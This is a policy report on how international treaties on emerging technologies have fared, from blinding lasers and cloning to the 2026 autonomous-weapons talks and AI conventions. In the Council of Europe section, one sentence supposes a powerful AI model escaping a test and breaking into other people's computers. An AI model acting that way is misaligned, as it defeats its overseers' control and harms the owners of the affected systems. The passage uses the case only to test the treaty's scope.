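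| Human cloning | Dolly the sheep, and doctors' plans to clone people | UN General Assembly | Nobody | Non-binding declaration, 2005 | No global treaty |
| Weapons in space | American missile defence plans | Conference on Disarmament | The United States, Russia and China | Draft, 2008 | No treaty |
| Marine geoengineering | Plans to fertilise the sea with iron | London Protocol on dumping at sea | A few companies and research groups | Amendment, 2013 | Not in force |
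| Telecommunications | Growth of the internet | International Telecommunication Union | Mainly American companies | Revised regulations, 2012 | Members divided between two versions |
| Cybercrime | Russian campaign for a UN treaty | UN General Assembly | Nearly every country | Convention, 2024 | Not in force |

### Blinding laser weapons

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target. By the 1980s some were also developing lasers that could destroy an enemy's eyesight. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked a Red Cross conference to declare the use of lasers against people illegal. Doswald-Beck (1996) recalls in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few governments wanted such weapons and most of the others thought they were science fiction.

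The International Committee of the Red Cross then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The experts studied how the weapons worked and what sudden blindness does to people. At one meeting they compared blindness with other battlefield injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. When governments agreed to review the CCW because of landmines, Sweden had to press hard to get them to consider lasers too. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all.

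Two products changed the debate over blinding lasers in 1995. At an arms fair in South-East Asia, the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber", which it advertised in a sales leaflet as able to injure enemy soldiers' eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. In July, 51 members of Congress asked the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban. On 1 September Perry prohibited American forces from using lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

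This was a considerable reversal. American companies had been developing laser weapons since the mid-1970s, and military studies called them "highly effective force multipliers" (Peters 1996, *Blinding Laser Weapons*). But American intelligence had warned since the late 1970s that the Soviet Union was interested in them too, so a ban would also protect American soldiers.

The CCW Review Conference's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits using or transferring lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their functions. Armies may still use lasers to find targets or attack optical equipment. Delegates in Vienna set aside only four half-days for the subject and adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. The negotiations on landmines at the same conference broke down.

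Ten governments wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. The protocol therefore has no inspections and allows states to develop and stockpile the weapons, as FAS points out.

The protocol banning blinding laser weapons took effect on 30 July 1998. It was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet used in battle, according to a Red Cross statement in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998). China and Russia had joined by 1999, and the United States joined in 2009. On 5 October 1995, the day delegates settled the protocol's text, the US Army had received orders to stop its rifle laser programme.

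The ban is an impressive result, but militaries gave up little, because laser weapons need a direct line of sight and soldiers already had rifles for targets they could see. Within weeks, an army lawyer tried to narrow the ban, arguing in a memorandum that it covered only mass blinding, not the blinding of individual soldiers. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996.

### Modified organisms

Farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. By 1999 the United States, Argentina and Canada had about 99 per cent of the world's land planted with these crops. Many developing countries had no laws on them and worried that plants grown from imported seeds would spread or crossbreed with local plants.

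Members of the biodiversity convention opened talks on a protocol in 1995. The main grain exporters negotiated as the Miami Group, which included the United States even though it was not a party to the convention and could only observe. They feared that a demanding approval procedure would disrupt the grain trade. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but governments reached agreement in Montreal the following January.

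The compromise treats seeds and food differently. The importing country must receive notice before the first shipment of modified seeds for planting. It can then assess the risks and decide whether to admit the seeds, and it may refuse them even if the science is uncertain. Grain for food, animal feed or processing needs no such notice. Exporters only have to state in the shipping documents that it "may contain" modified organisms.

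The Cartagena Protocol entered into force in 2003 and has 173 parties, including China, Brazil and India. The United States, Canada and Argentina have never joined, so by the usual measure its coverage was poor at the start. But importing countries can apply the rules at their own borders, so American seed companies have to follow them to sell there.

The protocol's influence has limits. When Europe's delays in approving modified crops were challenged at the World Trade Organization, the panel declined in 2006 to apply the protocol because the three countries that brought the case were not parties to it. Importing countries could also have passed similar laws without the protocol, though many had little expertise and it gave them a model.

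### Human cloning

In 1997, scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Four years later, two fertility doctors said they intended to clone a human. France and Germany proposed a global convention against reproductive cloning, meaning the creation of a cloned child. In December 2001, the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a mandate for negotiating the convention, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

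Hardly any government defended reproductive cloning, but governments disagreed about research cloning, in which scientists create cloned embryos to obtain stem cells but never implant them in a womb. The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban this too, while Britain, China, Belgium and others wanted to leave it to national law. France and Germany suggested banning reproductive cloning first, but supporters of a total ban thought this would imply that research cloning was acceptable.

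In November 2003 the UN General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question of a convention on human cloning. A year later, to avoid another divisive vote, the committee gave up on a convention. The Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions (Arsanjani, 2017, *Negotiating the UN Declaration on Human Cloning*).

According to UN News (2005), the British delegate said that the declaration would not affect Britain's position, and blamed the failure to secure a convention on governments that would not let others permit controlled research. China also voted against it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The United Nations Human Cloning Treaty Debate, 2000-2005* judges the declaration mostly inconsequential.

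Linking several issues had helped the high seas talks because each side gained something from the package. In the cloning talks, one side added an issue that the other could not accept. The failure of those talks may not have mattered much in practice, because many countries have banned reproductive cloning themselves and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists.

### Weapons in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit but not conventional weapons. Russia and China began calling for a wider ban in 2002, the year the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences. In February 2008 they submitted a full draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. The treaty would have banned placing any weapon in space or using force against objects there.

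The American objections were partly technical. The draft had no means of verification, and it did not stop states from developing or stockpiling ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. China had tested such a missile in January 2007, creating thousands of pieces of debris. The United States destroyed one of its own failing satellites with a ship-launched missile nine days after the draft appeared. The draft would have restricted the space-based interceptors that interested the United States, while letting Russia and China keep the weapons they were working on.

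Russia and China revised the draft in 2014, but the Conference on Disarmament works by consensus and never opened negotiations. The United States proposed its own limits in 2022, when it promised not to carry out destructive missile tests against satellites. The General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to urge other states to do the same, with Russia and China voting against. Each side has thus proposed rules that would restrict its rivals more than itself.

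### Marine geoengineering

Iron feeds plankton, which absorb carbon dioxide, so some scientists think adding iron to the sea could slow climate change. In 2007 the American company Planktos planned to do this near the Galápagos Islands and sell carbon credits. In a non-binding decision in 2008, members of the London Convention and Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, agreed that only legitimate research should go ahead. In 2012 an American businessman and a Canadian indigenous community put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific without the Canadian government's permission.

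The London Protocol's members adopted a binding amendment in October 2013. It prohibits the types of marine geoengineering listed in an annex unless a government issues a permit, and only research can qualify for one, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. The annex covers only ocean fertilisation so far. Members can add new techniques to the annex without rewriting the main rule, which is sensible for an unpredictable technology.

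The amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, and Britain became the first to accept it only in 2016. Ten years after adoption, about half a dozen of more than 50 parties had accepted it. The IMO reports that the parties drew up a work plan at their 2025 meeting to increase ratifications.

Other changes to the same treaty show how much the procedure matters. In 2006 its members amended an annex to allow carbon dioxide storage under the seabed. The change took effect in about three months because amendments to annexes bind every member that does not object. A 2009 amendment on exporting carbon dioxide for storage changed an article, so two-thirds of the parties must accept it, as the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains. It is not in force either, but in 2019 the members agreed that interested governments could apply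 it provisionally. Those governments had storage projects waiting, whereas few governments have felt a similar need to regulate ocean fertilisation.

### The telecommunication regulations of 2012

The International Telecommunication Regulations of 1988 dealt largely with international telephone calls, at a time when governments owned most telephone companies. When members of the International Telecommunication Union met in Dubai in December 2012 to update them, many countries wanted the new text to cover spam and network security. The United States and its allies feared that governments would use such clauses to justify controlling the internet.

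The head of the International Telecommunication Union had promised that its 2012 conference in Dubai would revise the International Telecommunication Regulations by consensus. Near the end, however, Iran called for a vote on a clause about states' right of access to telecommunication services, and the clause passed by 77 to 33. The United States, Britain and others then said they could not sign the revised treaty. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 did.

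The outvoted countries lost little by refusing the revised regulations. Most of the leading internet companies were based in those countries, and private technical bodies, rather than the regulations, set most of the internet's standards. The revised regulations took effect in 2015 for the states that accepted them, but did not give those states control over the internet.

### The UN cybercrime convention

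Russia helped prepare the Council of Europe's 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime but never signed it. It objected to a clause on cross-border access to data, which it considered a threat to sovereignty. In Just Security, Alexander Seger argues that Russia's real aim was a system in which each government controls the information its citizens see. Seger was a senior official responsible for the Budapest Convention, so he is not neutral, but Russia's own drafts support much of his argument because they included offences such as extremism and incitement to "subversive" activities.

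Russia failed to get negotiations on a UN cybercrime treaty in 2010 but won a General Assembly vote for them in 2019, by 79 to 60, over American and European objections, as Gulf Today's *UN gives green light to draft treaty to combat cybercrime* (2019) reports. The countries that lost the vote still attended the negotiations, which began in February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. When the negotiating committee could not reach consensus, it needed a two-thirds majority to make a decision.

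Those countries largely determined the result. Seger finds that the main provisions come from the Budapest Convention, while the committee rejected most of Russia's proposals. Members must criminalize hacking, online fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material. Their police must be able to preserve, search and intercept electronic data and help investigators abroad. Walker and Oliveira (2024), in *The final call*, found that many countries mainly wanted to share electronic evidence.

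At the last negotiating session for the UN cybercrime convention, Iran tried to delete a clause stating that the convention does not permit the suppression of human rights. The proposal failed by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UN Adopts Controversial Cybercrime Treaty*. Russia and India voted with Iran. Russia had complained that the text was "oversaturated with human rights safeguards", as Inquirer's *UN approves its 1st treaty targeting cybercrime* reports. The negotiating committee agreed on the convention in August 2024, and the General Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 December.

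In Human Rights Watch's *Joint Statement on the Signing of the UN Convention on Cybercrime* (2025), nineteen organisations urged governments not to sign the convention. They mainly object that it requires governments to share electronic evidence about any "serious crime", defined as any offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. Some countries punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government that severely. The convention also has no procedure for suspending a member that persistently abuses human rights. The American digital rights group EFF adds that most of the convention's investigative powers are compulsory, while each state decides how to apply the safeguards.

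Security researchers often break into systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Technology companies and security experts worry that a badly written national law could treat these researchers as criminals. The convention acknowledges their work, but companies doubt that this will protect the researchers.

Defenders reply that the safeguards go further than those in earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025) compares the texts and reaches the same conclusion. A government can also refuse to help a foreign investigation that would violate these protections, and the EU has promised that its members will refuse in such cases, according to MediaLaws' *From sceptic to signatory*.

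The right of refusal can protect a dissident whose emails are on a server in Germany, if German officials examine the request carefully. It does not help someone whose data is in a country willing to cooperate with the requesting government. The safeguards therefore work best where people are already best protected. However, repressive governments could exchange evidence before the convention existed, so some of the harm that critics describe would happen without it.

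By 4 December 2026, just over a year after the signing ceremony in Hanoi, 96 countries had signed the UN Cybercrime Convention, but only three had ratified it, of the 40 needed for it to take effect (Propp, 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The high seas agreement had more than a dozen ratifications at the same stage. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three as Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam, all of which refuse to let other members take disputes to the International Court of Justice. Qatar has also excluded the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming, and sharing intimate images without consent.

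Russia itself has not ratified the convention. According to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’*, the government planned to send it to parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo think the convention would be much weaker without the United States, which has still not signed, because most of the data that foreign investigators want is stored there.

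**Russia's second attempt**

To get agreement on the UN Cybercrime Convention in 2024, governments promised to negotiate a protocol on additional crimes, which they will meet to discuss in January 2027. China has proposed making it a crime to use AI to spread false information intentionally. Russia's draft covers extremism, "offenses involving historical content" and the criminal use of AI, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want evidence of a gap in the law before they accept new offences. Governments have not even agreed on the rules for meetings of the convention's members, mainly because they disagree about the role of outside organisations.

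### Whether technology makes treaties obsolete

The cybercrime convention is strong evidence that texts on technology need not become useless quickly. Its negotiators copied much of it from a treaty written in 2001, before smartphones and cloud storage were common. The older text had lasted because it described what criminals do, such as entering a system without permission, rather than the equipment they use. Anjum and Abdalla argue that, for the same reason, the new convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI.

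The laser protocol has also lasted, because it defines the weapon by its intended effect on the eye. However, it covers only permanent blindness, which leaves out lasers that dazzle people temporarily. In 2023 the Philippines accused a Chinese coast guard ship of using a laser that briefly blinded some Filipino sailors. China denied aiming it at them. The protocol would not have prohibited such a device even in wartime.

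Treaty definitions based on a technique become harder to apply as the technology changes. The Cartagena Protocol covers organisms with a "novel combination of genetic material" obtained through modern biotechnology. In 2000 this usually meant inserting a gene from another species. Scientists can now make small changes to an organism's own genes, and governments disagree about whether the result is a "novel combination".

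When rules are broad, governments still have to agree on what they mean in particular cases. Human rights groups object to the cybercrime convention partly because its duty to share evidence is so broad. An annex that members can update avoids some of this problem, but it is useless until the rule it belongs to takes effect, as the geoengineering amendment shows.

### Civilian and military uses

The negotiators of the 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons dealt with dual use by banning laser weapons designed to blind, not lasers in general. Rangefinders remained legal, although some can blind, because they are not designed to do so. This made agreement possible but left a device's legality dependent on its designers' intentions, which outsiders can rarely check. A ban on production would have needed inspectors, as the Chemical Weapons Convention has.

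Checking intentions is even harder in space. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also damage it, so a ban on "weapons" may achieve little without rules on how satellites are used. Cloning raised a similar problem because medical research and reproduction both begin with the same cloned embryo. Supporters of a total ban doubted that anyone could prevent reproductive use once laboratories were producing such embryos.

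These cases suggest that dual use makes a treaty difficult to verify more often than it makes agreement impossible. Governments accepted the laser ban without inspections because a secret stock of blinding weapons would have given a rival little advantage. The United States did not accept a ban without inspections for weapons in space, where a hidden capability could disable the satellites its armed forces depend on.

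### Giving up an unknown advantage

Britain and China opposed a total cloning ban partly because research on cloned embryos might lead to new treatments, though neither could know how valuable that research would be. This fits the argument that governments hesitate to give up an uncertain benefit. By contrast, the United States had worked on laser weapons for about twenty years before it gave up the ones designed to blind, so it had a good idea of what it was losing.

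The main exporters of modified crops knew what the crops were worth to them when they refused to join the Cartagena Protocol, so uncertainty does not explain their refusal. Their advantage was already large, and farmers and seed companies wanted to keep it. Waiting until a technology is better understood can therefore make a treaty harder to achieve.

The problem with acting early is that few governments care. Most ignored blinding lasers in the 1980s, and most parties to the London Protocol have not accepted its geoengineering amendment. The British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma in 1980. A new technology is easy to control, but the reasons to control it are hard to see. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on the technology that it is hard to control.

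The ban on blinding lasers came at an unusually good moment, when a Chinese sales leaflet at an arms fair had convinced governments that the weapon was real but no army yet relied on it. Only about six months passed between the fair and the Vienna conference, but the Red Cross had been collecting evidence since 1989 and already had a proposed text.

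## The talks on autonomous weapons

The convention that banned blinding lasers in 1995 has also been the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These talks are the closest precedent for a worldwide binding rule on AI. They began in 2013, and thirteen years later governments have agreed to draft a text but have not agreed whether it will be legally binding.

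### From first discussions to guiding principles

In May 2013 Christof Heyns, a UN human rights expert, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. That November the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked their chair to hold an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The CCW's review conference in December 2016 then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to every member. The group consists mostly of diplomats and decides by consensus. The UN cancelled the group's first session, planned for August 2017, because several governments had not paid their dues.

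In 2019 the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. Under these, the laws of war apply fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because responsibility cannot pass to a machine. The principles prohibit nothing, which is probably why every government could accept them.

Many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty at the next review conference, in 2021, but the United States, Russia and India opposed this. The Biden administration suggested a non-binding code of conduct instead, so the American preference for voluntary rules predates the current administration.

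In November 2023 the members gave the group until 2026 to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a voluntary text.

### Votes in the General Assembly

In July 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. That autumn Austria and others took the subject to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on it every year since.

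| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | States against | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia | A report on governments' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | A finished set of elements |
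| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States | Negotiations under the CCW |

The 2025 resolution asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups. The United States voted for the first two resolutions and, under President Trump, voted against the next two. China abstained in 2026.

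These majorities overstate the support for a treaty. A government could vote in 2026 for negotiations under the CCW knowing that Russia or the United States could block them. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign itself counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and only about a dozen against. According to Jurist, halfway through the November review conference the campaign had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding text.

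### The expert group's text

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, began circulating a "rolling text" of the elements in 2024 and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 countries took that position a year later, including 66 members of the CCW. Those 66 are just over half of the convention's 128 members.

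The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the report's text covers potentially lethal systems that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. It excludes weapons for which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the time. It would therefore probably exclude a drone that steers itself for the last kilometre towards a tank its pilot has picked.

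For the weapons it covers, the text lists measures to help armies obey the existing laws of war:

- Commanders should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command.
- They should limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation.
- They should be able to stop or disable a weapon where feasible.
- Armies should guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

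The Red Cross objected that governments had only confirmed general principles, without agreeing on any specific prohibition. It wanted bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was dropped from the final report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful, calling the report "not the ceiling, it is the floor" at an event described in the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026).

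Much of the 2026 text is more detailed than the 2019 principles, but those principles already included the rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

### Proposals for the 2026 review conference

The group's mandate was about to expire, so the Seventh Review Conference had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol drafted within a year. Their proposal did not specify what the protocol should prohibit, as Løvold notes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). They argued that governments should settle the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than discuss them all again first.

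Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the CCW committee, proposed a slower plan, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States proposed an even slower plan that excluded a treaty.

| Plan | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
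| Schialer | Binding protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that governments can revise a voluntary text as technology and tactics change, and can apply it without waiting for ratifications. It added that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

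The point about revision is fair for detailed technical rules but is weaker against a short prohibition, such as a ban on weapons that target people. The claim about civilians may well be true of some weapons, such as systems that shoot down incoming missiles, but supporters of a treaty mostly want to ban particular weapons and regulate the rest.

Russia also argued that existing law was enough. According to Jurist, it had insisted in an earlier paper that the talks balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and stay within the consensus framework.

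### The week in Geneva

Russia blocked the agenda when the conference opened on 16 November 2026. Diplomats had expected it to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak (Løvold, 2026, *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*). Governments continued talking that week without adopting an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and some details are second-hand because the decisive talks were closed. But the wording changes Løvold reports show how the mandate weakened.

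A clear majority had backed Schialer's plan early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around all its main provisions and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. During the night, supporters of a treaty repeatedly gave ground, accepting first a "protocol", then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements".

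At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". It no longer guaranteed a treaty, but Russia reportedly still objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both terms were gone. Delegates said privately that the Russian ambassador had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference finished shortly before five on Saturday, 21 November.

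According to these accounts, Russia raised the last objections. The United States had also opposed a treaty mandate all week. Because Russia did not drop its objections, nobody found out whether the United States would have blocked the two o'clock text on its own.

### The mandate governments adopted

The experts are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The final document leaves the instrument's legal nature open, as the 2023 mandate did. The group must consider how existing law applies to autonomous weapons, what would help governments carry out that law, and whether it needs to be codified or developed. In its report to the members' 2028 meeting, the group must recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

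The group will meet for ten days in each of 2027 and 2028, starting on 1 March 2027. The formal negotiations on the nuclear weapons ban also took about twenty days, so the schedule would leave enough time to write a treaty if governments agreed on one. Officials put the cost of a ten-day session at $348,700.

Russia or the United States could block a binding protocol by objecting in the group or, later, at the 2028 meeting. Even if the members adopted one in November 2028, it would take effect only six months after 20 states had consented to it. The laser protocol took nearly three years to enter into force under the same rule. At that speed, a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind its first states in the second half of 2031.

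The convention's last new limits on using a weapon were the revised mine rules of May 1996. A fifth protocol, on explosive remnants of war, was adopted in November 2003 and requires members to clear, or help to clear, unexploded shells and bombs after the fighting ends. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites a Guardian report that the convention had produced no new law on weapons in 30 years, which is correct only if it means new limits on using a weapon.

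### A failure or a first drafting task

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that governments had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Beatrice Fihn, who founded Lex International, called the result "pushing the can down the road for two more years", and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that governments had settled for talking about the problem for a fourteenth year. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) describes the Secretary-General's 2026 deadline as a deadline for starting treaty negotiations. This was an easier goal than the finished treaty he had originally requested, and governments met neither.

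Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the talks, and his country's foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Nakamitsu praised a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

This is a small step forward. From 2023 the experts were collecting elements for a possible text, and now they must write the text itself, in two years instead of three. Vague wording did lead to a treaty on the high seas, but those talks took place under the General Assembly, where a majority could outvote the last opponents. The space debris guidelines, which have stayed voluntary, are a closer parallel. On that evidence, the most likely outcome in 2028 is a non-binding document or another extension.

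### The case for leaving the convention

Løvold concludes that governments serious about protecting people will now have to go elsewhere. The General Assembly could open negotiations by vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban and the cybercrime convention. If all 193 UN members voted, a two-thirds majority would require 129 votes, and the campaign counts 130 countries that want a treaty. Abstentions would lower the number needed.

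The Assembly would also include about 65 countries outside the CCW. It could consider how police and border guards use autonomous weapons, while the CCW deals only with armed conflict. The CCW's procedures are also barely working. Its 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks.

The alternative is a separate process outside the UN, like those that led to the bans on landmines and cluster munitions, in which only governments that accept the aim of a ban take full part. In a General Assembly process, Russia and the United States could attend and propose exceptions.

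### The case for staying

Moving the talks to a new forum has a drawback, which is that the main military powers usually stay out. 日本時事新聞 argues that a treaty might restrict Japan's weapons but not its neighbours', because Russia, North Korea and the United States voted against the October resolution and China abstained. In 2024 the Japanese government called for "effective rules" instead of legally binding ones, and for all countries with advanced technology to take part. Governments of countries near Russia may reason the same way, as five did when they left the landmine convention.

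Public disapproval would also be harder to mobilise than it was against landmines or cluster bombs, which investigators can identify from what they leave on the ground. An autonomous drone may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, so a government outside the treaty could deny using one and a member could cheat.

Staying in the talks is worthwhile only if the major powers would eventually accept binding rules, and there is little sign that they would. The United States has preferred voluntary rules under two presidents, and Russia would not even accept the word "negotiate". China might be easier to persuade. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover almost nothing in service. One of its conditions is that nobody can switch the weapon off once it is launched.

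Governments could postpone the choice between the two routes. They could let the experts write until 2028 and take the text to the General Assembly if one or two states block it, as Australia did with the nuclear test ban and the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did in 2013. But they would lose two years, and the text would contain concessions to states that might never join. Activists say that armed drones have already attacked targets on their own in a few conflicts, though armies do not yet use such weapons widely. By 2028 more armies may depend on them, which would give their governments a stronger reason to refuse a ban.

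## What governments have agreed and proposed on AI

Governments have produced two treaties on AI. One, from the Council of Europe, is about human rights, and the other founds an international organisation in Shanghai. Apart from the talks on autonomous weapons, everything else is a voluntary declaration, a dialogue or a proposal.

| Text | Form | Who has joined | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
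| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Treaty, not in force | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | Signed | No |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement (July 2026) | Treaty founding an organisation | 29 states have signed | No | Signed |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue (2025) | General Assembly resolution | Open to all UN members | Voted against appointing the panel | In favour |
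| Finnish-Norwegian call (September 2026) | Voluntary | 20 countries and the European Commission | No | No |
| US-China dialogue (September 2026) | Voluntary | Two countries | Yes | Yes |
| Paris Declaration (November 2026) | Voluntary | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No |

The United States and China have not both signed any of the multilateral texts in this table. But both endorsed the voluntary Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the EU agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm.

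### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. It also drew up the Budapest Convention on cybercrime. Its members negotiated the AI convention with the EU and eleven other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel. The organisation opened the text for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

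Parties must keep the use of AI by public authorities, and by companies working for them, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Their main duties are to:

- assess the risks of AI systems before and during use, and act on what they find;
- make sure people can get enough information to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights;
- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
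- consider banning or suspending uses of AI that they think are incompatible with human rights.

The convention's last duty comes closest to limiting AI itself, but it only requires governments to consider a ban, and each government decides for itself whether a use is bad enough to need one.

The convention has large exemptions. A government need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

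Negotiators argued longest about private companies. The United States wanted the convention to cover them only if a government chose to include them, while the EU wanted them covered from the start. Under the compromise, every party must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the convention's rules to them directly or by taking other measures, and must declare which it will do.

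The Dutch government's register entry for the Council of Europe convention contains three declarations on how the convention's rules will cover companies. Norway will apply the rules to companies directly. The EU will apply them through its AI Act, a 2024 law that already binds companies selling or using AI in Europe. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures" but did not specify any.

If an American company trained a very powerful model and used it only in its own laboratories, it would probably face no new restriction under the convention, even if the United States had ratified it. The company would not be acting for the state, the US government could choose its own measures for the private sector, and the model might count as research. The research exemption would be harder to claim if the model escaped a test and broke into other people's computers. Even then, the convention has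 no inspectors or penalties. Parties report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that.

Most governments have been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention. Wahl, in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 signatory countries and the EU after the first year. Albania, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and North Macedonia have signed since. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no other signatory had followed by late October.

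The convention will take effect a little over three months after five parties have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications must come from countries that are. If those four ratifications came in December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027, almost three years after its adoption, which is about a year longer than the median for comparable treaties now in force.

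Part of the delay may come from the EU's role. None of its 27 members has signed separately, and if they leave ratification to the EU, only the Council of Europe's other 19 members can supply the missing ratifications. Fifteen of those have signed. They include Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, but also Andorra, Liechtenstein and San Marino, which have little AI industry to regulate. China, Russia and India are outside the convention.

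### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). These countries and China account for all 29, so the United States and the EU's members appear to be absent.

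China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports that the organisation will be independent and intergovernmental, and that the purposes of the UN Charter will guide it. It will aim to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". Neither China Daily nor Stan reports any limit on the systems that members or their companies may build, test or release.

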